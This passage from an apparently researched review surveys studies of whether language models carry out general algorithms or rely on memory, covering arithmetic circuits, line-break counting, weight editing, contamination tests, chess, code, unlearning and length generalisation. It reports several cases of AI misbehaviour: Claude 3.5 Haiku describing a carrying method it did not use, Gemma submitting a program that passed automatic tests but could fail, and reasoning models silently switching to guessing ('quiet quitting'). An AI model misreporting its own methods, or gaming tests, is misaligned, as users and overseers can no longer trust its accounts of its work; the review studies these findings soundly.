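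The circle with period 100 would be enough to find the last two digits if the model could read it perfectly, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart. As in the clock network, extra circles make it easier to tell the right answer from its neighbours. On every circle, 95 and 195 are at the same point, so the model has to use the line to tell them apart.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also used patching to test whether the models use the helix. They gave GPT-J a problem with a different first number, then inserted the fitted helix for the original number and measured how far the score of the original answer rose. At the most effective layer, the helix produced 86% of the rise that came from inserting the model's complete activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. Removing the helix from the activation did about as much damage as removing the whole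 activation, so the helix matters for addition. It did less well on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, where a generic summary of the activations worked better, so the model probably uses something in addition to the helix for those tasks.

In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, a small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, moved the helices for the two numbers to the final token position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 combined them into a helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turned that helix into the answer.

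The evidence is weakest for the step that combines the two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that this step uses the same trigonometric identities as the clock, but they could not isolate it. They found that GPT-J could still complete 80% of the prompts with only 1% of its neurons working normally. When they replaced the inputs of those neurons with formulas based on the helices, the model kept about 75% of that performance, so roughly a quarter is unexplained even among the neurons they selected. The helix for the sum also had less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, and they suggest that rotation may be one of several methods working together.

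The two accounts are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. A neuron whose activity rises and falls once every ten numbers can look like a heuristic for answers ending in 5, and one that follows the circle with period 100 can look like a heuristic for a range of answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the representation that such neurons take as input, while Nikankin and colleagues describe what the neurons respond to and which answers they make more likely. Nobody has shown that all the heuristics come from the helix, and Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as only part of the mechanism. Their study also covers four operations, whereas the detailed case for rotation concerns addition.

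### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers studied one of the company's production models without choosing in advance a type of rule or curve to look for. They used the method from *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, which replaces the layers of neurons with a more interpretable component trained separately to imitate them. The component consists of features, each of which tends to be active for something people can describe, such as a number ending in 9. For a given prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph, a map of the features that contributed to the answer and their effects on one another.

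The graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku has two main paths, which run in parallel.

The first path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. That feature then activates one for a sum near 92.

The second path finds the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 activates a feature for adding a number ending in 9, which in turn activates one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. This third feature acts as an entry in a lookup table and activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

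Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. The estimate of 92 is off by 3, which is close enough for the last digit to determine the exact answer.

Neither path carries a 1. Column addition would give 85 without the carry, but in Haiku the tens digit comes from the estimate, which already accounts for both whole numbers.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same features as before, with no carrying step. A plausible explanation is that Haiku learned to explain addition from people's descriptions of the school method, while gradient descent shaped the circuit that adds, and nothing in training required the two to agree. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of how it reached an answer.

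The model also uses the lookup feature for 6 and 9 outside sums written with a plus sign. The feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

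This reuse is strong evidence that the model does not store a separate answer for each context, although the entry itself is memorised, like the single-digit sums used in column addition.

The trace shows less about how much of Haiku's addition depends on these two paths, because each graph covers only one prompt and the replacement component only approximates the original neurons. The graphs also don't explain why attention heads draw on some positions and not others. In their wider set of case studies, the researchers warn that their simplified accounts almost always leave out part of the mechanism.

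### When partial rules add up to an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised sums, while Kantamneni and Tegmark call what they found an algorithm. The disagreement is partly about what "algorithm" means, since an algorithm can have parts that look like heuristics as long as the whole procedure always gives the right answer.

An algorithm can have parts that work independently. For example, every whole number from 0 to 1,000 has its own combination of remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13. A program could find a sum in this range by computing its three remainders separately and combining them at the end. Each remainder alone would leave at least 77 candidates, but together they would leave one.

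The combination has to cover every case. Llama3.1-8B comes close on two-digit sums, getting 98% right, but GPT-J gets only 80.5%. All three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested did worse on larger numbers. This could be because some rules don't extend to larger numbers, or because the representation becomes less precise for them.

The range of inputs matters even more. A rule for the last digit works for whole numbers of any length, but a neuron for results between 150 and 180 cannot help with results in the thousands. The estimate in Haiku's first path has to be less than 5 away from the true sum, however large the numbers are. That means an error below 5% for a sum near 100, but below one part in 20 million for a sum near 100 million. The two paths could not handle numbers of that size unless the model also worked through them in smaller groups of digits.

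These findings are best described as a set of procedures with a limited range. The procedures are more general than a table of 10,000 answers, because the models use the same parts for many different sums, but they are much narrower than column addition.

Other models may add differently because they split numbers into tokens differently. The open models in these studies process a short number as one token, while Gemma-2-9B processes each digit separately and needs some further procedure to combine them. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion might not hold for models that process digits separately.

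### Counting characters to the end of a line

Arithmetic prompts may not show language models at their best, because most text contains few bare sums. Line breaks are far more common. Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a maximum line width, and a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends. This is hard because the model's input doesn't include the number of characters in each token.

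Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where lines break in fixed-width text. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks correctly with high probability at every width.

In the team's main example, the line width is 50 characters and the current line already has 42. The next word would be "aluminum", which needs ten characters with the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight remain, so the right prediction is a line break. Haiku gets there in four steps:

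1. It counts the characters in the current line. Several attention heads each make a rough estimate, based on the number of tokens since the last break and an average length of about four characters, and then correct for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer together account for 93% of the variation in the true count. Adding heads in the second layer raises this to 97%.
2. It measures the line width by counting the characters between earlier line breaks.
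3. It compares the two. Haiku represents each count as a position on a curve that twists through several dimensions. Certain attention heads rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads respond strongly when the line is nearly full, whatever its width.
4. It compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. The two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

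The comparison in the third step needs several heads. One gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the outputs of others vary most in different parts of the range, and the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes all the values.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the proposed steps by intervening on them. Removing the six dimensions that hold the character count greatly increased prediction errors only where the next token was a line break. Changing the internal count without changing the text switched Haiku's prediction between a line break and "aluminum".

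They also used the mechanism to predict a new kind of mistake, which is a harder test than explaining known successes. Some of the counting heads respond to the symbol "@@", which marks the start of a section in lists of code changes, where a count might restart. The team inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to the symbol as well as the previous line break, and the insertion disrupted Haiku's prediction of the next break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, but a few, mostly related to code, disrupted the prediction much more.

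The procedure is general in that the same heads handle many widths and any words, but it is also approximate. The researchers could typically read the count early in the network only to within about five characters. When they applied the flat boundary from the last step to real text, it separated line breaks from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the shortfall comes from uncertainty about the next word.

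Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines, how it handles documents in which the width changes, or what it does when a word consists of several tokens. In their early attempts, a straight-line formula predicted the character count from Haiku's activations almost perfectly, although Haiku represents the count on a curve. Predicting a quantity from a model's activations therefore doesn't show how the model represents or uses it.

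Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on Haiku, because Anthropic doesn't release its weights. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports an attempt to reproduce the work in open models, using the same kind of wrapped text. It found that a model's size alone did not determine how well it predicted line breaks.

### Removing the weights that recite

The studies so far start from one task and look for its circuit. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) started instead with a model's weights. They divided the weights by how widely the model uses them, removed the specialised part, and measured which abilities got worse.

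Their measure, loss curvature, is how sharply the prediction error rises when the weights change slightly in a particular direction. A direction that helps with one memorised passage has high curvature for that passage but little for anything else, so it looks almost flat when averaged over a large amount of text. Directions that many different texts rely on keep a high average curvature. Removing the flattest directions should therefore damage recitation more than general abilities.

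The team estimated the curvature of OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training text is public, from about 20 million tokens. They then edited three of its 32 layers, keeping the directions that accounted for 60% of the total curvature. Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word. Afterwards it completed 3.4%. On a separate set of historical quotations, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Other abilities suffered much less:

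| Type of task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The model can evidently do some logical reasoning without the weights it needs for recitation. But the edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

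The edit damaged arithmetic more than factual recall. In one word problem, the edited model worked through the same steps as the original, up to 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. On a harder benchmark, its score in mathematics fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while computer science stayed at about 26%.

The experiment doesn't establish that the model had memorised its sums. The method ranks directions by how much a broad sample of text depends on them. Exact addition matters for only a small part of that text, so the directions used by an addition circuit could rank as low as those used to recall a memorised passage. Merullo and colleagues similarly say that the arithmetic problems may be memorised, or that precise calculation may need narrowly used directions. They mention the helix as an example of the kind of structure that their edit could have damaged.

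The edit's effect on factual recall depended strongly on how common the type of fact was. Accuracy barely changed for the most common types, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for one of the rarest, the names of companies' chief executives. The study gives good evidence that recitation and logical reasoning depend on different weights. It also shows that the weights used for arithmetic are specialised, but not what they compute.

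### No circuits yet for the strongest models

No published study appears to trace an addition or counting circuit in any of the strongest models of 2026. Gurnee and colleagues issued a version of their paper in January 2026, but it is still about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. The other models in these studies are open ones from 2024 or earlier, and most have fewer than 10 billion parameters.

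Newer models might have more exact versions of the same circuits, or different ones. They also often write out intermediate steps or run code before they answer, in which case a circuit that adds two short numbers in one go would be only a small part of the procedure. Large models probably contain some reusable arithmetic procedures, because studies have found them in several different models, including one commercial product. But these studies don't show how far those procedures extend in the models that companies now sell.

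## Tests that change the problem but keep the rule

Outsiders can't examine the weights of most frontier models, but they can choose which problems to test them on. A model that has learned a general procedure should do about as well on unfamiliar problems as on familiar ones with the same rule, while a model that retrieves memorised answers should do worse as the problems look less like its training data.

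Comparing a model's results on familiar and unfamiliar problems is fair only if nothing else differs between them. Unfamiliar problems are often harder, and a model that applies a sound procedure unreliably will make more errors on harder problems. The size of the change matters too. Changing the numbers in a well-known problem will expose a model that has memorised the answer, but not one that can combine the answers to similar problems.

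### New school problems written to match old ones

GSM8k is a public set of school mathematics word problems that developers have long used to compare models. Since anyone can download it, a model may have been trained on its problems and solutions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, using a new set called GSM1k. They showed people examples from GSM8k and asked them to write original problems of similar difficulty.

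The two sets are similar in the share of problems that people solve, the number of steps and the size of the answers. Zhang and colleagues also asked people to pick out the new problem from a group of four old ones and one new one. People chose correctly in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

Almost every version and size of the Phi and Mistral models did clearly worse on the new problems. The frontier models of the time, from the GPT and Claude families, showed little difference.

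The exact figures differ between versions of the paper. A summary dated May 2024, when the first version appeared, gives drops in accuracy of up to 13%. Zhang and colleagues kept revising the paper until November, and the version they published at the NeurIPS conference gives a maximum of 8%. The later figure is the better one to use. Both versions show the same pattern across model families.

Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k problems word for word tended to have larger drops. This relationship accounts for only about a third of the variation in the models' ranking (a squared rank correlation of 0.36, or 0.32 in the earlier summary). Zhang and colleagues therefore doubt that memorised test problems are the full explanation. A developer could also inflate a score by training on similar problems, or by choosing the saved copy of a model that does best on the benchmark. Even the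 models with large drops still solved many of the new problems.

The result shows that the frontier models weren't simply reciting stored answers to GSM8k, but they could still be relying on lookup-style generalisation, because the new problems are so similar to the old ones that people can't tell them apart.

### Chess positions that nobody plays

The chess study by Pleiss and colleagues includes positions much further from the training data. Its three sets of 500 positions range from well-known openings, through positions reached by random moves, to boards with pieces scattered at random. The rules of chess are the same in all three sets.

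Each model received a chess position as a line of text and had to recommend one move. Pleiss and colleagues used Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, to measure how much the move worsened the player's position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn's value. A move that loses fewer than 10 centipawns is about as good as Stockfish's own choice, and one that loses well over 100 is a blunder.

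They tested three generations of OpenAI's models, and ran GPT-5 both with minimal reasoning and with a moderate amount. The table gives the share of illegal moves, and the average loss when the move was legal:

| Model | Illegal, well-known | Illegal, random moves | Illegal, scattered | Loss, well-known | Loss, random moves | Loss, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% | 54 | 394 | 749 |
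| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% | 36 | 325 | 535 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% | 26 | 292 | 537 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% | 9 | 70 | 186 |

On the scattered positions, the legal moves of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning were no better than random moves. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at their lowest reasoning settings, also did worse on these positions. Gemini made illegal moves in 0.2% of the well-known positions and 51.6% of the scattered ones. For Claude, the figures were 2.2% and 72.0%.

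The fall in move quality is the weaker evidence, because the scattered positions are also harder to play. Pleiss and colleagues ran the same positions through Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learned only by playing against itself. Its average loss ranged from about 4 to 54 centipawns across the sets, a factor of nearly 14. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, counting each illegal move as a loss of 1,000 centipawns, the factor was about 16. Much of the decline could therefore come from difficulty rather than unfamiliarity.

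Pleiss and colleagues put more weight on the illegal moves. A player who knows the rules may need longer to apply them to an unfamiliar board, but shouldn't break them more often. The researchers did not test people on these positions, but they cite an experiment in which both experts and novices made errors less than 1% of the time on a simple chess task, even with unfamiliar symbols for the pieces.

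Checks also complicate this comparison. A player whose king is under attack (in check) must deal with the attack at once, which makes most other moves illegal. The player to move is in check in only 2 of the 500 well-known positions, but in 270 of the scattered ones. Those 270 positions account for between 57% and 97% of each model's illegal moves on scattered boards. In one of them, GPT-3.5 tried to promote a pawn and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning tried to capture a piece, both ignoring the check.

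These errors look like the result of a heuristic. A model that followed the movement rules for each piece but ignored checks would make illegal moves in very few familiar positions and in about half of the scattered ones. This heuristic can't explain all the errors, because GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% to 51.7% between the second and third sets even when the player wasn't in check. With moderate reasoning, though, GPT-5 made illegal moves in only 0.9% of the scattered positions without a check, compared with 21.9% of those with one.

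Claude's 72.0% rate of illegal moves on scattered positions includes answers that were cut off. Pleiss and colleagues limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, and 200 of the 500 reached that limit because Claude reasoned in writing when the instructions asked only for a move and a short explanation. Excluding those answers lowers the rate to 54.3%, which is still very high, although the remaining positions are not a random sample.

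Pleiss and colleagues also argue that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because each 1,000 reasoning tokens reduced GPT-5's loss by 22.5% on well-known positions but only 3.8% on scattered ones. This comparison is misleading because GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on a well-known position and 17,000 on a scattered one. Even if perfect play had cut the loss on scattered positions by 100%, the reduction would have been only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens. A sound procedure also takes more steps on harder problems, so it too can show a smaller reduction per token.

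A better reading of the same data is that a model can't reliably apply the rules of chess to strange boards from its weights alone, but does much better when it can work through the position in its context. On scattered positions, the rate of illegal moves fell only from 67.6% with GPT-4o to 65.0% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning. With more reasoning, GPT-5's rate fell to 12.4%. The study includes no model released after February 2026, and GPT-5 is the only model it tested above the lowest reasoning setting.

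### Reworded tasks and renamed variables

In programming, a test can make much smaller changes without changing the task. Renaming the variables in a program doesn't affect what the program does, so a model that understands the code should be able to ignore the new names.

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, looked for memorisation in eight open code models with 7 to 33 billion parameters. On 19 benchmarks, they reworded the instructions or replaced variable names with random ones, in five steps of increasing strength. At each step, they averaged each model's performance on each problem over three answers, and the largest drop from one step to the next was the problem's sensitivity score. They reasoned that a memorised solution fails abruptly when the prompt stops matching the original, while a general method loses accuracy gradually, if at all.

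Most of the models scored below 0.4 on most of the tasks that involved writing code from a description. The clearest exception was StarCoder, which scored about 0.8 on the APPS benchmark. Its training data is known to have included APPS, so memorisation is a plausible explanation. But the training data also included another of the benchmarks, CodeContests, and StarCoder's score there was not similarly high, so training on a benchmark is evidently not enough to produce a high score.

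The low scores are harder to interpret. Researchers have long suspected that two widely used collections of real software faults, Defects4J and CVEfixes, leaked into training data. Yet the models scored only 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other repair benchmarks, and less than 0.1 on CVEfixes. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have generalised, but also that a model which has seen many near-copies of the same code may handle small changes to it without having learned anything more general.

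High scores are ambiguous as well, since a model may fail on a reworded problem because it lacks the knowledge to solve it. The score measures only a drop in performance, so a model that does equally badly at every step gets a low score. The measure is useful for finding suspicious combinations of model and benchmark, but it doesn't show whether a model has learned an algorithm or is drawing on a broad store of similar examples. None of the eight models was at the frontier.

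Another test compares well-known datasets with new ones. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026) asked eight models to predict how accurately four published algorithms would work out cause and effect in a dataset. The models gave a range for each score, and these ranges contained the true average only 15.9% of the time, compared with 36.5% for ranges drawn at random. The models were right more often on well-known datasets (17.7%) than on newly generated ones (11.7%), which Venkatesh and colleagues take as a sign that the models remembered results.

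Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight, scored 47% on the new datasets and 36% on the old ones. Venkatesh and colleagues still attribute its success to memorisation, because its predictions for one heavily studied algorithm were worse on new data. That result rests on 5 correct ranges out of 16. The task also has little bearing on whether a model can carry out an algorithm, since a programmer can write a correct sorting program without being able to guess its running time on a particular machine.

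### Making a model forget an algorithm

The other tests in this section changed the problem to make it less familiar. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) changed the model instead. They tried to remove its knowledge of a famous algorithm, then gave it a problem that the algorithm solves.

The study covered 20 algorithms from computer science. One is Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others. It repeatedly picks the nearest remaining point and checks whether going through that point shortens the routes to its neighbours. The main experiment used three models whose weights are public. Two are versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters: "Thinking", which writes out long reasoning, and "Instruct", which does not. The third is Gemma-4-12B, which also reasons.

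Removing knowledge from a trained model is called unlearning, and Zhao and colleagues did it separately for each algorithm and each model. It had two stages:

1. They replaced the algorithm's name in a set of questions with a random string, so that the model answered as if it had never heard of it. They then put the real name back into the questions and answers, and trained the model on about 3,000 of these pairs.
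2. They used reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. The model answered questions about the algorithm, and a second language model acted as judge. An answer earned a reward only if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm. To prevent the model from merely learning to open with a refusal, each answer had to begin with words claiming to remember. Training on about 20,000 ordinary programming and mathematics examples was meant to protect the model's other abilities.

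Afterwards, the judge found no knowledge of the algorithm in 90 to 96% of the models' answers to test questions, on average.

The models then had to write a program that was correct and fast enough to rule out simpler methods. Each had 128 attempts per algorithm, spread over eight versions of the problem. In each attempt it could run code and submit up to 20 times, and after a failure the same model, acting as a critic, tried to explain what had gone wrong. Zhao and colleagues also repeated the test with a general hint, and again with the method explained step by step. The table shows the share of successful attempts, averaged over the 20 algorithms:

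| Model | Before unlearning, no hint | After, no hint | After, general hint | After, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0% | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Without hints, all three models failed on every attempt to recover nine of the algorithms: Strassen's matrix multiplication, Pollard's rho, the Hungarian algorithm, Stoer–Wagner, Hierholzer's, Manacher's, Knuth–Morris–Pratt, the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform and the Boyer–Moore majority vote.

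Difficulty explains most of the pattern. A programming website rates the difficulty of practice problems for 18 of the algorithms. At least one model recovered 11 of the 12 easier algorithms, and no model recovered any of the 6 harder ones.

The majority vote algorithm, which finds the item that makes up more than half of a list, is the exception among the easier ones. It reads the list once and remembers only a candidate and a counter. Gemma instead came up with a program that picks up to 64 items in a fixed pseudo-random order and counts how often each occurs. The program passed every automatic test, but Zhao and colleagues rejected it when they read the code because it could fail on an unlucky list. A model that fails to recover an algorithm may still have invented something.

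Feedback from the critic helped the models persist. Without it, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's answers got shorter after each failure. The model succeeded in 20.5% of attempts without the critic's feedback, 30.1% with its own feedback and 36.6% with feedback from a stronger model, but it recovered the same number of algorithms in all three cases.

### Suppressing only the name

Zhao and colleagues also tried a much lighter intervention that did not change the weights. They blocked the model from producing the tokens that begin the algorithm's name, common misspellings of it, and the names of related algorithms. They tested the two smaller reasoning models and two larger ones, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, without giving them hints.

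Success rates fell by 19 to 39% in relative terms. Gemma-4-12B went from 80.3% to 48.9%, a drop of 31 percentage points, or 39% of its original rate. The two larger models lost the least, 19 and 21%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models rely too heavily on recall prompted by the name.

In some cases a model could still use the method without its name. Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 93% of the Dijkstra problems, describing the steps in its own words. But its score fell from 69.5% to zero on the Stoer–Wagner problem, which asks how to split a network in two by cutting connections with the lowest total weight. In the example Zhao and colleagues give, it proposed cutting off the single point whose connections had the lowest total weight, which isn't always the best cut.

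The results show that retrieval helps a model select a procedure, but the procedure may still be general. Similarly, a person who can't think of a technique's name may take longer to remember how it works, but would still be using the technique once they remembered it.

The suppression also blocked more than names. For Dijkstra's algorithm in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the 42 forbidden tokens included the single letters "d" and "F", which programmers often use for variables. Gemma-4-12B's success rate fell to zero on Pollard's rho, where 176 tokens were forbidden, and on Stoer–Wagner, where 143 were. On average, suppression lowered scores by 3.7 points on a general programming test and 6.0 on a mathematics competition. These losses are much smaller than the average fall of 23.2 points in recovery, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking's recovery of the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform fell from 76.6% to zero with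 only 21 tokens forbidden. The names probably matter, but a control that blocked an equal number of unrelated tokens would give a better estimate of how much.

### Can forgetting reveal the ability to invent?

Zhao and colleagues treat the success rate after unlearning as a rough upper limit on a model's ability to invent the algorithm, because the model may still have some knowledge of it. The results for Dijkstra's algorithm show that this concern is justified. The judge still found traces of the algorithm in 18 to 28% of the models' answers after unlearning, and Gemma-4-12B's success rate rose from 52.3% to 88.3%.

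But unlearning can also make the rate too low by damaging the model's general reasoning. Gemma's average score on the mathematics competition fell from 82.2% to 68.0%. It fell to 45.6% when the target was the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform and to 53.3% when it was the Hungarian algorithm, so Gemma's failures on those two algorithms come from copies that were worse at reasoning in general. Qwen3-4B-Thinking lost only about 4 points on average and failed on the same nine algorithms, so this damage can't explain all the failures.

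The training may also have taught the models to avoid an idea rather than to forget it. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the judge was instructed to withhold the reward from any answer that correctly described the central mechanism, even if the model presented it as a fresh derivation. Zhao and colleagues kept the programming problems out of this training to limit the effect, but the models could still have carried the avoidance over to them.

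With step-by-step hints, both reasoning models succeeded at least once on all 20 algorithms, so they could still write the programs. This shows they could follow a given method, which is easier than thinking of one.

Neither Qwen model had solved the Strassen problem without hints before unlearning, so only Gemma's failure on it can count as an effect of unlearning. With these qualifications, the study is good evidence that small open models depend on remembered methods for hard algorithmic problems, but weak evidence about frontier models, which are much larger.

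It also answers a narrower question than whether models have algorithms, since most programmers who can use Strassen's method learned it from a book and could not have invented it.

### Problems without a known answer

Researchers can test a model on open mathematical problems instead of making it forget answers it has seen. If nobody has found the answer to a problem, it can't be in the training data, so the model can't have memorised it. But someone may have published the answer in an obscure place, so mathematicians have to search the literature as well as check the proof.

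Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that systems built on language models have already produced new results of a related kind. FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) found algorithms that outperform the best known human designs on selected tasks, which is strong evidence against the claim that such systems can only repeat what people have written.

A new answer may still recombine known methods, as most human mathematics does. But recombination is harder than lookup-style generalisation, because the average of two similar proofs is usually not a proof, and known steps have to fit together exactly. A model that can reliably make them fit has some general procedure for checking or constructing arguments, even if every step comes from its training data.

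The model's share of that procedure depends on the system around it. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve place a language model in a harness that runs its proposals, scores them and feeds the best ones back. A model that is right once in a million proposals could succeed this way, with the harness doing most of the selection. A solved problem is therefore much more informative when the developers also report how many attempts the system made, which problems it failed to solve, and any help it had from people.

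These successes don't contradict the failures that Zhao and colleagues found. Their models had 128 attempts at each algorithm, whereas systems such as FunSearch rely on very large numbers of proposals. Further rounds of revision rarely led a model to an algorithm it had not already recovered. Zhao and colleagues suggest that fresh attempts may produce a wider range of algorithms, since each can start in a different direction.

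## Problems longer than those seen in training

Researchers can also make a problem unfamiliar without changing its rule by making it longer. For example, they can train a model on sums of numbers with up to eight digits, then test it on 50-digit numbers. There are so many possible long sums that almost none is close enough to a memorised one for the memorised answer to help. Researchers use the term "length generalisation" for success on inputs longer than any seen in training. They can measure it strictly only in models they have trained themselves, because outsiders don't know how long the longest examples in a frontier model's training text are.

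Longer problems also make it easier to detect heuristics that usually give the right answer on short ones. The carry shortcut described earlier, which looks only one column back, is 91% accurate on numbers of up to three digits, but about 9% accurate with 50 digits and less than 1% with 100.

### Errors multiply with length

A correct procedure also fails more often on longer problems, unless the model carries out every step perfectly. If each step succeeds with probability p and one mistake ruins the answer, a problem of n steps comes out right with probability pⁿ:

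| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Falling accuracy on longer problems doesn't alone prove that a model hasn't learned an algorithm. A model whose accuracy falls from 90% on 10-step problems to 37% on 100-step problems may be following the right algorithm throughout, with a constant error rate of 1% per step.

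A smooth decline in accuracy as sums get longer doesn't prove that a model has learned an algorithm. Each extra digit multiplies the carry shortcut's accuracy by about 0.95, so it declines much like the accuracy of proper column addition with a 5% chance of error in each column. As with shorter sums, only the pattern of errors distinguishes the two.

The calculation also assumes that mistakes go uncorrected, but a system's accuracy on long problems depends on how it checks its work as well as on the rule it follows. Suppose a model did each step three times and took the majority answer. If its mistakes were independent, an error rate of 1% per step would fall to 0.03%, and it would solve 97% of hundred-step problems instead of 37%.

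### Finding longer routes without written working

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential operations before producing each token. If a task needs more sequential steps as it gets longer, a single pass through the layers will eventually not be enough. Apple's *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* conjectures that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program solves the task at every length. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. Some tasks that are easy for an ordinary computer have no short RASP program.

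In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested length separately from other kinds of novelty. They trained small transformers from scratch to find shortest paths on grid maps with some connections blocked. The transformers first trained on random walks on all the maps, which taught them which points were connected, and then learned shortest paths on one map only. Given a start and an end, they had to write the route as a series of compass directions, without any working beforehand.

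The networks found a shortest path in more than 90% of cases on maps where they had never seen one, as long as the path was no longer than those in training. They did much worse on longer paths, even on the map they had trained on. Their success rate was 77% for paths of 21 to 30 steps and 53% for paths of 31 to 40.

To find out whether ordinary errors explained this, the researchers split each long path into two halves that were short enough to fall within the training lengths, and gave the network each half as a separate problem:

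| | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves solved separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole path solved, when both halves were | 81.1% | 58.9% |

The success rate on the halves fell only slightly, but the success rate on whole paths whose halves were both solvable fell by 22 points. Tong and colleagues conclude that the main problem is combining the pieces reliably, rather than an accumulation of hard pieces.

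Splitting the path does make the halves easier in one respect, because it gives the network a point on the best route that it would otherwise have to find itself. But a general method for shortest paths would find that point, so the result is still good evidence that these networks learned a method with a limited range. Their success on unseen maps shows that they learned something more general than a stock of routes. Adding slightly longer examples to the training data helped, while more elaborate ways of generating answers raised scores but did not fix the failures on long paths.

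These networks had eight layers and had to answer without writing out any working. A frontier model can write out its working, and each token it writes allows another pass through its weights, up to its length limit.

### From following an algorithm to guessing

Extra room helps only if the model uses it. *RELIC*, a study by Petty, Hu and colleagues published in July 2026, tested whether models do, using made-up grammars. A grammar here is a list of replacement rules, such as "S becomes A B" and "A becomes C D", which are applied until only words are left. The model sees the rules and a string of words, and has to decide whether the rules can produce the string.

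A standard algorithm solves every such problem. It works out which rules could produce each pair of neighbouring words, then each group of three, and so on up to the whole string. The work grows in proportion to the number of rules and the cube of the string's length, so a string of 50 words takes 125 times as much work as one of 10. Because a program generates the grammars at random, a model has almost certainly never seen any of them before.

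Petty and colleagues tested eight models in April and May 2025, including OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Most did well on small grammars and short strings. On the larger grammars, which had at most a few hundred rules, all eight models scored close to chance.

As the problems grew, the reasoning models eventually wrote less, whereas a model that kept following the algorithm with occasional slips would have written more and more. Where the researchers could read the reasoning, they saw models move from identifying and carrying out an algorithm to relying on guesses and faulty heuristics. OpenAI hides the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so for those two the change of strategy is an inference. The researchers call this change "quiet quitting", because a user who sees only the final yes or no can't tell that the method has changed.

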